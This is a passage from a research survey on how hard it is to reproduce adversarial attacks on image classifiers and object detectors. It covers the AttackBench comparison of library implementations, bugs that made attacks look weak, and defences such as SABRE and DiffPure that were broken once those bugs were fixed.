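Moulton and colleagues call the process time-consuming and exhausting but give no hours.

### Where the effort goes

The best breakdown of the time rebuilding takes comes from outside robustness research. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes a side project to rebuild a system that learns from human feedback, which took eight months instead of the expected three. Getting the program to work in even a simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version. If rebuilding attacks is similar, an estimate based on program length will be far too low.

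The first step is understanding the method, and no study measures how many hours that takes. The nearest substitute is Raff's count of readings, which was four or more for 52% of the papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked the hours that people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs spent rebuilding recent papers. Their scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still absorbing the paper. After 48 hours, the best of three attempts at each of three papers met an average of 41.4% of the weighted requirements. Those hours include time when only the computer was working, and they aren't divided between reading and programming.

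No study measures the time spent filling gaps in papers. Raff did not record why attempts failed, but recalled four main causes: unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that readers had to work out themselves, and missing settings. Current software computes gradients automatically, so missing gradients should matter less for attacks on neural networks. Each guess at a missing setting may need a full run, and five missing settings with four plausible values each give 1,024 combinations.

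Nobody has measured how much work it takes to adapt interfaces either, whether fitting DPatch to a new detector's loss and box format or finding old packages for VeriGauge. A small error of this kind can cause a long delay. Rahtz forgot to normalise pixel values in one of the two places that needed it, and took a couple of months to find the problem. The accuracy figure for that part of the system had looked fine throughout.

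Few people report how much computing a rebuild took, though it is the easiest part to measure. Rahtz used 442 hours on rented graphics cards and thousands of hours on ordinary processors, and spent about $850. Part of the cost came from repeating runs, because settings that had seemed reliable worked in only one of three reruns. The $850 is a poor guide to the price of rebuilding an attack, because it was for reinforcement learning, which needs unusually long runs. People who are short of money or equipment often scale down the test. *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, which rebuilt a training method for robust models, used a different model and dataset for this reason. Its conclusions were similar to the original paper's, but there was no way to tell how closely the results matched.

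### Why checking has no natural end

The last part of the work is checking that the rebuilt program is the same attack as the one in the paper. Starace and colleagues found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt, even with a detailed list of requirements and the authors' clarifications of unclear points. Each list had taken several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. Someone rebuilding an attack alone usually has no such list and no clarifications.

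A programmer who has a reference implementation can check a rebuilt attack quickly. They give both programs the same model, image and starting pixels, turn off the randomness, and compare the gradient and the altered image after one step. If the results differ, the fault is in that step. The programmer can stop checking once the results match at every step, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Without reference output, a programmer can usually check a rebuilt attack only against a final score. That score depends on every part of the program, so a low one doesn't show which part is wrong. After fixing one bug, the programmer can't tell whether others remain. If trying more settings doesn't help, the right combination may still have been among those tried. Even a matching score doesn't prove the code is correct, because two mistakes can cancel out or the programmer may have adjusted the settings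 until the score matched. For a new model, there is no published score to compare against.

People rebuilding an attack stop when they meet a standard they have chosen or run out of time and computing power, and they can reach different verdicts on the same work. Three teams examined a paper on attacks that make a model less fair by corrupting its training data. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and found it difficult even with the original code. They supported three of the paper's five main claims after rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions. In a report with the same title, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) confirmed most of the claims and published corrections for the rest. The third report, by Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022),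 has a title marked "[¬Re]", which the journal uses for failed replications.

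## Controlled comparisons of implementations of the same attack

When two people rebuild an attack and get different scores, their code may be the cause, but they have usually also used different models, images or amounts of computing. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) held those factors fixed in *AttackBench*. They collected versions of 20 published attacks from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib), along with the original authors' code where they could get it.

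They count 102 implementations, but a program that supports several measures of the size of a change to an image counts once for each. Of the four measures they used, $\ell_0$ is the number of altered values, $\ell_1$ the total size of the alterations, $\ell_2$ the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and $\ell_\infty$ the largest single alteration.

The targets were nine image classifiers, five trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and four on the larger ones of ImageNet. One model in each group had no defence, and the rest had some defence. All 102 implementations were run on the CIFAR-10 models, but only 35 were run on the ImageNet models, because Cinà and colleagues dropped some that had done poorly. That makes 650 combinations of implementation and model. The paper reports 815 experiments in total and does not explain the difference.

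### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench limits an attack's use of the model without requiring edits to the attack's code. It puts a wrapper around the model, and the attack calls the wrapper exactly as it would call the model. For each image, the wrapper counts forward passes, which compute an output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. An attack may use 2,000 passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps if each step needs one pass of each kind. After that, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can run to its end without crashing but can't make progress.

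The wrapper also stores the smallest successful change the attack finds during its search. Many implementations return only the last image they tried, the bug that Pintor and colleagues had found in four popular libraries. Storing the best result lets AttackBench compare how well the programs search, but it also hides this bug. A tester who calls one of these libraries directly would get the last image, so the differences between libraries may be larger in practice than in AttackBench's tables.

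Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model. Others, including PGD, start from a size limit and look for any adversarial example within it. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues ran each attack of the PGD type at ten limits. They doubled the limit after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one limit that worked and one that didn't, then narrowed the gap between them. They split the 2,000 passes across the ten runs, which left about 100 steps for each. They kept the default settings except for the number of steps.

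### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by how close it comes to the smallest changes that any of the implementations found. For an attack $a$, let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the model's robust accuracy when changes may be as large as $\varepsilon$. Plotting this against $\varepsilon$ gives a falling curve, and the area under it is

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

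This area equals the average, over all images, of the size of the smallest change the attack found, counting 0 for images the model already got wrong and $\varepsilon_0$ for images on which the attack failed. A stronger attack therefore has a smaller area.

For comparison, Cinà and colleagues build an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any implementation found. Its area is $A_*$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size at which it has broken every image. If $\rho$ is the model's accuracy without an attack, a completely useless attack would have an area of $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$. The score, called local optimality, is the attack's improvement on that figure as a share of the best attack's improvement:

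$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

Take a model with a clean accuracy of 0.95 and a range of 2.5, and suppose the areas are 1.2 for the attack and 0.9 for the best combination:

$$\xi = \frac{0.95 \times 2.5 - 1.2}{0.95 \times 2.5 - 0.9} = \frac{1.175}{1.475} \approx 0.80$$

With a score of 80%, this attack needs changes that are a third larger on average than the best (1.2 against 0.9). The score also depends on the hardest image, because that image sets $\varepsilon_0$. If a single harder image raised $\varepsilon_0$ to 5 and barely changed the areas, the same attack would score 92%. Comparing two attacks on one model is therefore safer than comparing scores across models. For their rankings, Cinà and colleagues average the score over all the models in a dataset and call the result global optimality.

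A reader who implements the formula exactly as printed in the conference version can get the wrong score. Cinà and colleagues print $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ there, where the extended version has $\rho$. Read literally, $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ is the robust accuracy at the largest size, which the best attack has reduced to zero. The attack in the example would then score 1.2/0.9, or 1.33, and weaker attacks would score higher than stronger ones. The text beside the formula makes the intended meaning clear.

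### Gaps between versions of one attack

The table gives the mean optimality score (in percent) over the five CIFAR-10 models, calculated from the per-model results in the paper's appendix. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. FMN and DeepFool search for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and BIM is an earlier attack similar to PGD.

| Attack | Measure | Authors' code | AdvLib | Foolbox | ART |
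|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | $\ell_1$ | 91 | 81 | – | 26 |
| APGD | $\ell_2$ | 93 | 91 | – | 72 |
| APGD | $\ell_\infty$ | 97 | 96 | – | 77 |
| FMN | $\ell_2$ | 89 | 91 | 54 | – |
| FMN | $\ell_\infty$ | 90 | 90 | 90 | – |
| DeepFool | $\ell_2$ | 41 | – | 41 | 32 |
| BIM | $\ell_2$ | – | – | 88 | 23 |
| PGD | $\ell_2$ | – | 55 | 80 | 82 |

In the first row, APGD falls from 91% in the original code to 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues trace the drop to ART's default of starting the search from five random points, while the original code and AdvLib start from one. Five starts use up to five times as many passes at each size limit, so the allowance runs out before the program has tried the smaller limits. The default is poorly suited to the benchmark's rules, but it is hardly a bug. A tester with one fixed size limit and plenty of computing time would probably benefit from the extra starts.

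The drop from 91% to 26% also seems to overstate the effect of that setting. The code that scored 91% is APGD-$\ell_1$, which the attack's inventors later designed for this measure. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) cites only their earlier, general paper for its version. ART also used five starts for the other two measures, where the gap was about 20 points instead of 65. Much of the difference in the first row may therefore come from comparing two different algorithms.

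The gap also varies greatly between models. Under $\ell_\infty$, ART's APGD scored 93% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, and the original code scored 99%. On a model trained with extra generated data to resist attacks, ART's version scored 64% and the original 98%. A tester who checked ART's version only on an ordinary model could reasonably conclude that it worked, then use it on a defended model and overestimate that model's robustness.

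No library was consistently better or worse than the others. ART did badly with APGD and BIM but had a much stronger PGD than AdvLib under $\ell_2$. Foolbox's FMN matched the authors' code almost exactly under $\ell_\infty$ but fell 35 points behind it under $\ell_2$. The widest gap for a single model was on BIM, where Foolbox scored 95% and ART 0.7%. ART's version still fooled that model on 93% of the images, but only with changes far larger than necessary. Cinà and colleagues do not explain this result.

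The original code did not consistently beat the library versions either. On CIFAR-10 it usually matched or slightly beat the best library version, but on ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 96% under $\ell_2$ and 97% under $\ell_\infty$, while the original APGD code scored 36% and 39%. The paper's table of top performers conflicts with the $\ell_2$ gap because it lists the two versions together. The charts for individual models support the original code's lower score, since its APGD is missing from the best seven on every ImageNet model.

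Cinà and colleagues point out that the two versions use different losses by default. The original code uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and AdvLib uses a loss based on the differences between the model's raw class scores. That may be part of the reason, but the losses also differed on CIFAR-10, where the original code did slightly better. AdvLib was also faster. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, its version of a targeted form of APGD took 169 seconds and the original took 626, with almost identical scores.

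### Crashes and silent failures

*AttackBench* lists five programming errors among its contributions but describes only three, all of which stop the program:

- The authors' code for BB, an attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, because the program looks for an entry past the end of a list.
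- Foolbox's FMN crashes under $\ell_0$ when it tries to push the image back inside the permitted limits, again by reading past the end of a list.

The description of the DeepFool error may be slightly off, because no image should have the label 10 when ten classes are numbered from 0 to 9. Cinà and colleagues also mention that only AdvLib lets a user set a different size limit for each image, but the other libraries are missing a feature here, not making an error.

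The appendix contains a failure that the paper does not discuss, and it is more dangerous than a crash because the tester gets no sign that something is wrong. In the main tests, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. The program still finished normally and reported a success rate of 5.2% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, which made the model look almost perfectly robust. That is exactly the share of images the model misclassifies with no attack. When Cinà and colleagues ran images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, the same code was among the best under $\ell_\infty$, with a score of about 98%. The fault could lie in TorchAttacks or in how its code interacts with the wrapper.

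This case also shows that the published scores are unreliable for implementations that usually fail. An attack that finds no adversarial examples should have an optimality of zero, but TorchAttacks' APGD scored 66% on that model. ART's version of BB scored 63% on a model where it found none and 0.5% on one where it found a few. The comparison of versions above should be affected much less, because every implementation in it fooled each model on at least 78% of the images.

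### The Carlini–Wagner attack in five libraries

Success rates are a more reliable way to compare implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, since some of them often failed. Under $\ell_2$, the attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies while the model still gives the right answer. A constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $c$ is too small, the attack makes tiny changes that don't fool the model, and if it is too large, the changes are bigger than they need to be. The program therefore repeats the minimisation with several values of $c$ to narrow in on a good one.

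ART's version deliberately uses line search, which its documentation calls "a major difference" from the original. At each step, the program tries several step lengths along the same direction and keeps the best, by default halving the length up to five times and doubling it up to five times. By default, ART also tries only 10 values of $c$ with at most 10 iterations each, or 100 iterations in all, whereas most implementations default to 10,000 steps, according to Cinà and colleagues. These numbers are not directly comparable, because an iteration with line search takes more computation than an ordinary step. But the default search is still short for an attack that the same documentation recommends as one of the primary tests of a defence.

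AttackBench tested five library versions of the attack under $\ell_2$, but not the original code. The versions differed most on a CIFAR-10 model whose defence works by making gradients hard to follow. The table shows how often each version fooled that model with no limit on the size of the change to the image, and the robust accuracy a tester using it would have reported.

| Version | Images misclassified (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
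|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.5 | 65.5 |
| Foolbox | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvLib | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| CleverHans | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| TorchAttacks | 51.4 | 48.6 |
| ART | 36.9 | 63.1 |

A working attack should have a success rate close to 100% here under the no-limit check that Carlini and colleagues recommend, but ART's version left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. Two testers could both have truthfully written that they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, yet the one using ART would have reported that the model was very robust, while the one using Foolbox would have reported that it had no robustness at all.

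ART's shortfall comes partly from the number of backward passes it uses to compute gradients. Cinà and colleagues found that some Carlini–Wagner code computes the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. ART's version made about three backward passes for every forward pass and used up its allowance. It did much better on the undefended model, succeeding on 99.5% of the images. It is unclear whether ART ran with its default of 10 iterations, because Cinà and colleagues changed the number of steps in most versions of this attack to fit the allowance.

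TorchAttacks' version has a different weakness. It stopped after about 330 passes, a sixth of the number allowed. Ecosyste.ms lists a proposed change to the library, still open when recorded, that would fix bugs in this attack and add the search over values of $c$, which suggests that the library's version lacked that search.

### How library versions drift

An attack in a library can also change from one release to the next. NewReleases' *ART 1.5.1*, a copy of the project's release notes, describes a bug in PixelThreshold, an attack that alters individual pixels. The attack uses an evolution strategy, which tries a group of candidate changes and builds the next group from the best of them. Before the fix, it ran only one iteration regardless of how many the user requested, so it never improved on its first guesses. A tester who requested 100 iterations and saw the attack fail would have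 had no obvious reason to suspect that only one had run. The same release corrected how the attack scaled images with pixel values from 0 to 255.

The notes for neighbouring releases, available on PyUp, which tracks Python packages, list several other changes that would alter results. One changed how PGD handles random restarts. Earlier versions ran the attack from several starting points and kept only the results of the most successful run, whereas the new code keeps every success from any run. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one run fools the model on 40 and another on 35, with 15 images in common. The old code would report 40 successes and the new code 60, so the model's robust accuracy would fall from 60% to 40% with the same model and settings.

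Other changes brought ART closer to the original code. The developers rewrote part of the Boundary Attack to follow its reference implementation, and report that it now converges faster and finds smaller perturbations. Users of earlier versions had been running a weaker attack under the same name. The developers also changed how ART's DPatch initialises the patch for models whose pixel values don't run from 0 to 255.

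ART's version of the Wasserstein attack had a bug in how it measured the distance between images, and according to the notes, the reference code had the same bug. After the fix, ART no longer matched the reference code but was presumably closer to the method in the paper. A programmer who tested a rebuilt version step by step against the reference code would have copied the bug, and the tests would not have revealed it.

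A robustness test that used ART can therefore be repeated only if its report gives both the version number and the settings. The library has about 1.9 million downloads, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and more than a third of the downloads in one recent quarter were of older versions.

### Limits of the comparison

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) restates the main findings without new experiments and advises testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. It credits the 91% score for APGD under $\ell_1$ to AdvLib, but the original paper credits that score to the attack's own authors, and AdvLib's scores average 81%. Cinà and colleagues had promised to maintain an up-to-date leaderboard. In August 2025, the AttackBench project page listed the same 102 implementations and 815 comparisons as the original paper, and a web search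 in early December 2026 found no reports of later changes.

AttackBench mostly measures how attacks perform at their default settings. This is useful because many testers run attacks this way, but it penalises code that was meant to be tuned. It also does not distinguish bugs from unsuitable defaults, except in the few cases where Cinà and colleagues read the code. The benchmark's rules may favour attacks that search directly for the smallest change, since PGD-type attacks must divide their allowance among ten runs.

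The best attack in the formula is only the best of those tested. If all of them failed to find much smaller changes that fool some model, an implementation could score 98% on that model and still be weak, and adding a stronger attack to the benchmark would lower the scores of the others. Cinà and colleagues report in the paper's checklist that they did not test whether differences were statistically significant, so a lead of one or two points means little. Gaps of 20 to 60 points, measured on thousands of images, are too large to be due to chance.

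Some of the benchmark's authors have a stake in the results. Rony co-wrote AdvLib, and members of the team invented DDN, FMN and σ-zero, which all rank near the top. AdvLib's poor score for PGD under $\ell_2$ suggests that the team did not design the test to favor its own library. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the rankings.

All the tests used untargeted, gradient-based attacks that make small changes to the images given to a classifier. The optimality score depends on finding the smallest change that works. It has no direct equivalent for patches, because the attacker fixes a patch's size in advance and can give its pixels any valid value. The score does not apply to language models either, because text has no pixel values to adjust by small amounts. A similar test for patches would have to use the same detector, patch size and number of passes for every implementation,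 then compare the detector's mAP after each attack. For DPatch, the closest to such a test is still Lee and Kolter's experiment with two update rules on one YOLOv3 detector.

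## Defences that looked robust because the attack was weak

Researchers check a published robustness score by running a better or corrected attack on the same defence. If the score falls, the first attack missed adversarial examples. Its code may have worked but suited the defence badly, or the code may have had a fault, and the lower score alone isn't enough to tell which. Only faults in the code are relevant to the problem of missing and badly rebuilt code, but many re-tests mix the two.

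### Thirteen defences, attacked again

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and wrote up every one they chose, regardless of the result. Because the sample was selected for variety, it cannot give a failure rate for defences in general.

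By then, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Almost none had done so in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still weakened all 13 defences they examined. For 12 of them, the original authors replied and confirmed the results. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of these defences.

| Defence | Original test (%) | Re-test (%) | Main problem with the original test |
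|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50 | 0.16 | relied on gradients that the defence makes useless |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | unstable arithmetic in the code |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | too few iterations |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 | averaged finished images instead of gradients |

The ensemble result shows how much an attack's settings alone can change measured robustness. The original test ran PGD for ten iterations. Tripling the step size cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 iterations cut it to 10%. Three repeats brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues needed a different kind of attack only for the last few images.

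### Faulty code or the wrong attack

In most of the 13 cases, the attack code apparently worked as intended, but the attack was a poor choice. For example, *The Odds are Odd* proposes a defence that rejects an image if adding noise to it shifts the classifier's scores suspiciously. The paper tested the defence with PGD, which produces images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, and the defence caught most of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made images whose scores imitated those of an ordinary image from another class, and the defence caught none. Even a perfect reference implementation of PGD would not have revealed this weakness.

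The error-correcting defence passes its output through several exponentials and logarithms. These should roughly cancel out, but on a computer they lose precision, which ruins the gradients the attack needs. Accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. This was a sign that the attack was too weak. Removing the unstable steps and changing the loss took robust accuracy below 20%, and stronger attack settings lowered it further.

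*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* is harder to classify. Its authors wrote their own PGD instead of calling a library, and left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Each step then moves a pixel by the step size times the gradient, and the gradient is often 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident. With a gradient that small and a step size of 0.01, fifty steps move a pixel by at most 0.000005, about 1/6,000 of a typical limit of 0.031. The authors told Tramèr and colleagues that they had omitted the sign deliberately. Their paper does not define PGD, so a reader would assume the standard version and overestimate how hard the test was.

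A defence for speech recognition had no public attack code. The paper proposing it described a sensible adaptive attack, but the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, which suggests a fault in the program. Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the description and succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than an undefended system requires (a median of 46 against 41, on a scale of 65,536). They had several guesses about the fault but could not check them without the original code.

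The mixup inference paper describes different adaptive attacks in its main text and appendix, and the source code showed that its evaluation had used the weaker one. An attack that averaged the gradients at every step reduced robust accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same model scored without the defence.

### Six ways an attack can fail

Tramèr and colleagues diagnosed each defence by hand. Pintor and colleagues turned much of that diagnosis into automatic checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. For each of six attack failures, they give a fix and a measurement that detects the failure.

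| Failure | Indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use a stand-in gradient for that part |
| Gradients are random or erratic | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 nearby points | Average over many random versions |
| The code returns the wrong image | An earlier image fooled the model, but the returned one does not | Return the best image found |
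| The search stops too early | The loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten iterations | Change the step size or add iterations |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified model but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

The stand-in gradient in the first row is called BPDA. The program runs the awkward part normally to compute an output, but computes the gradient as if that part were a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged.

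A user checks for the first two failures before running the attack, because an uninformative gradient makes the rest pointless. After the run, the third, fourth and fifth indicators show which repair to make. If the attack still fails, the user checks the sixth. Pintor and colleagues can detect the failures automatically, but a person usually has to devise the fixes for the last two failures.

Pintor and colleagues re-tested k-Winners Take All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network. Small changes to the image therefore make the loss jump about. The original style of attack left robust accuracy at 67% on 100 images. The gradients were erratic on all ten images they sampled, and on 23 of the 100, the attack had found an adversarial example but then returned a different image. They averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points, kept the best image and added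 iterations, which reduced robust accuracy to 9%.

Returning the best image would alone have lowered the 67% to about 44%. The error mattered even more for a defence that applies random transformations to its input. That defence scored 32%, but the program had discarded a successful image in 33% of cases, so the error could explain nearly all of the apparent robustness. Because the defence is random, some of the discarded images might not have worked a second time.

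Pintor and colleagues found the same bug in four popular libraries. Their appendix lists the affected versions: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Earlier versions probably had it too. They want researchers to re-test every defence evaluated with the faulty code. They also found a related problem in AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks. If AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, which is useless to a tester who wants to try the result on a second model.

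Rows other than the third can also indicate a coding error. The missing sign in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* showed up as a search that stopped too early and got stuck. The same omission affected Deep Neural Rejection, a previously unbroken defence that four of Pintor's co-authors had helped to invent. Using more iterations and a loss adapted to the defence's option of rejecting an image reduced its robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

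### Coding errors in newer defences

SABRE, a defence from IEEE S&P 2024, filters an image before a neural network classifies it. Its inventors reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that their test code used BPDA, which replaced the filter's usable gradient with a worse approximation. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

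The inventors then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with another one-line change. One revision contained a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. In the next, rounding made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD could not update the input and the defence appeared to score 90%. The inventors replied that they had used BPDA only to make sure the defence was differentiable, and that they considered attacks designed specifically against SABRE outside the scope of their paper. They did not confirm Carlini's last break, despite several requests.

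The SABRE paper reports about 93% accuracy with changes of up to 0.5, which could have made a careful reader suspicious of the result, but finding its cause required the code.

The problem has also persisted in diffusion purification, in which an image generator adds noise to an input and removes it again before classification. This takes dozens of steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them needs a lot of memory, so the inventors of one such defence, DiffPure, approximated the gradient. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Later testers improved the approximation or computed the full gradient, but *ADBM* (2024) found that these later tests were still too weak.

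Many testers save memory by checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in all earlier checkpointing code for these defences. One involves a software package that rounds the times at which the program calls the cleaning model. If the checkpointing code ignores the rounding, it computes the gradient at slightly different times from those used to clean the image.

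Kassis and colleagues first corrected the gradients. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 62.11% to 48.05%, even though they used ten iterations where earlier work had used up to 100. They still counted successes the old way, so the drop is unusually clean evidence that faulty gradients had weakened the earlier attacks.

Kassis and colleagues' most dramatic result was for MimicDiffusion, another purification defence, whose robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 2.73%, but they also changed the scoring. They cleaned each image 128 times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any of the copies wrong. When they took a majority vote over the copies, which favours the defence, robust accuracy was 25.78%, so the stricter scoring cannot explain most of the drop. The original test could not compute meaningful gradients, because MimicDiffusion requires second derivatives, which the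 software switches off by default.

### How a weak baseline flatters a new attack

A badly rebuilt attack can also mislead readers when it serves as the baseline for a new one. Suppose an older attack fools a model on 70% of images with the original code, but on only 40% with a faulty rebuild. A new attack that succeeds on 65% would appear to be 25 points better, when it is really five points worse. Researchers proposing a new attack have tuned their own code and have little reason to look for bugs in the baseline.

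Cinà and colleagues warn that many evaluations of attacks use mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets, any of which can produce such a gap. Lee and Kolter's comparison may be an example, since their attack beat a clipped version of DPatch that they had supplied themselves.

DiffHammer and DiffAttack are attacks on diffusion purification that their inventors present as improvements on a plain gradient attack. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues tested this directly by rebuilding both with corrected gradients and running them beside the plain attack. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of two purification defences, DiffPure and GDMP, when an attack counts as successful if at least one of ten cleaned copies is misclassified. The figures for the older code come from the DiffHammer paper.

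| Attack | DiffPure, older code | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, older code | GDMP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 36.91 | 17.19 | 31.05 | 7.03 |
| DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 27.54 | 7.81 |
| DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 37.70 | 3.91 |

With the older code, DiffHammer beat the plain attack by 14 points on DiffPure. Correcting the gradients halved that lead and eliminated DiffHammer's lead on GDMP. With majority voting, DiffHammer led by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure and did nearly nine points worse than the plain attack on GDMP.

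Besides the correction, the columns differ in the plain attack, which was PGD in the older tests and the stronger AutoAttack in the new ones, so part of the improvement may come from that change. Kassis and colleagues also argue that specialised attacks are unnecessary, and this time they rebuilt their rivals' programs themselves. Their code is public, so the DiffHammer and DiffAttack teams can check it.

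New defences can benefit from weak baselines in the same way. The SABRE paper reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded over 70% of the time against adversarial training, the standard defence of training a model on adversarial examples. Carlini gives the correct figure as 11%, so the paper's table made SABRE's improvement look much larger than it was. The SABRE team said they had used a public implementation whose training attack ran for 7 steps instead of the usual 40.

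### When patches fail on realistic images

A working attack can also look weak because the task is hard. The benchmark *REAP* raises this possibility for patches. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues report that existing attacks fail on most of its realistic images of road signs.

They used DPatch, with PGD as the optimiser, against three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or misnamed it with the patch. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) on a version of the benchmark with 11 sign types, alongside results from a synthetic test in which a drawing of each sign appears on random backgrounds.

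| Patch (inches) | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | synthetic | 73.1 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| 10 × 10 | realistic | 39.2 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 | synthetic | 88.3 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| 10 × 20 | realistic | 56.1 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| two of 10 × 20 | synthetic | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| two of 10 × 20 | realistic | 82.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

The main finding holds for the smallest patch, but the middle size fools two of the detectors on more than half of the signs, and the largest fools all three on over 80%. The paper's text also understates the small patch's effect, giving the rise in missed signs as 8 to 12 percentage points when the figures in its table imply 23 to 32.

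The low scores could be due to a harder setting, weak attacks, or a poor rebuild of DPatch. The synthetic results are good evidence against a badly broken rebuild, because the attack succeeded almost every time in them with the largest patch. Hingun and colleagues also ran a second attack, RP2, and found no significant difference. A fault in shared code for pasting or optimising patches could still affect both attacks.

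The harder setting explains part of the gap. When the team removed the realistic lighting, the attack success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The synthetic test is also easier because the patch only has to work on one drawing of each sign.

Hingun and colleagues checked whether their attack was weak, mainly by testing it on detectors they had trained to resist patches. As expected, making a separate patch for each road sign was more effective than using one patch for a whole class, and it raised the attack success rate on the defended Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. Patches made for other models were usually less effective, also as expected. Random colour changes or noise during patch generation made little difference.

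Some results still look odd. On the defended Faster R-CNN, a patch made for the defended YOLOF succeeded on 7.0% of signs, while one made for Faster R-CNN itself succeeded on 5.1%. On the version with 100 sign types, the defended DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch and only 1.8% with a small one. Carlini treats higher accuracy under attack as a warning sign in the SABRE paper. Hingun and colleagues think DINO had overfitted to patches during training, which is plausible. They conclude only tentatively that the defended detectors are robust.

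None of these checks compares the rebuilt DPatch with a published DPatch score. We also can't tell from the name which update rule the program uses, and that choice made a large difference in Lee and Kolter's experiment. The realistic setting probably explains most of the gap from the synthetic test, but a better-tuned attack might do considerably better on the same signs.

### What shared test suites have solved

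Shared suites have removed much of the need for testers to write or tune their own attacks on image classifiers. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square, a black-box attack. A model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the suite as parameter-free, so testers do not have to guess a step size. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), and many scored far lower than originally reported. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and ranks the results, so every model on a leaderboard is tested with the same code.

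There is reasonable evidence that this works for standard classifiers. Pintor and colleagues write that newer automated suites lower scores on such benchmarks by only a small fraction and require much more computation. They also applied AutoAttack's two APGD attacks to six recent models, most of them from RobustBench, and called the evaluations unreliable because attacks with no size limit failed on some images. The warning is legitimate, but they did not produce lower scores within the usual size limits.

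The standard setting is an image classifier with usable gradients and no randomness, attacked with small changes to the whole image. AutoAttack covers other settings less well. Tramèr and colleagues note that it cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples. It also only partly broke two of the four defences that its developers and Tramèr's team both tested. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calls AutoAttack's reliability questionable for diffusion purification and notes cases in which its version for random models was weaker than the standard one.

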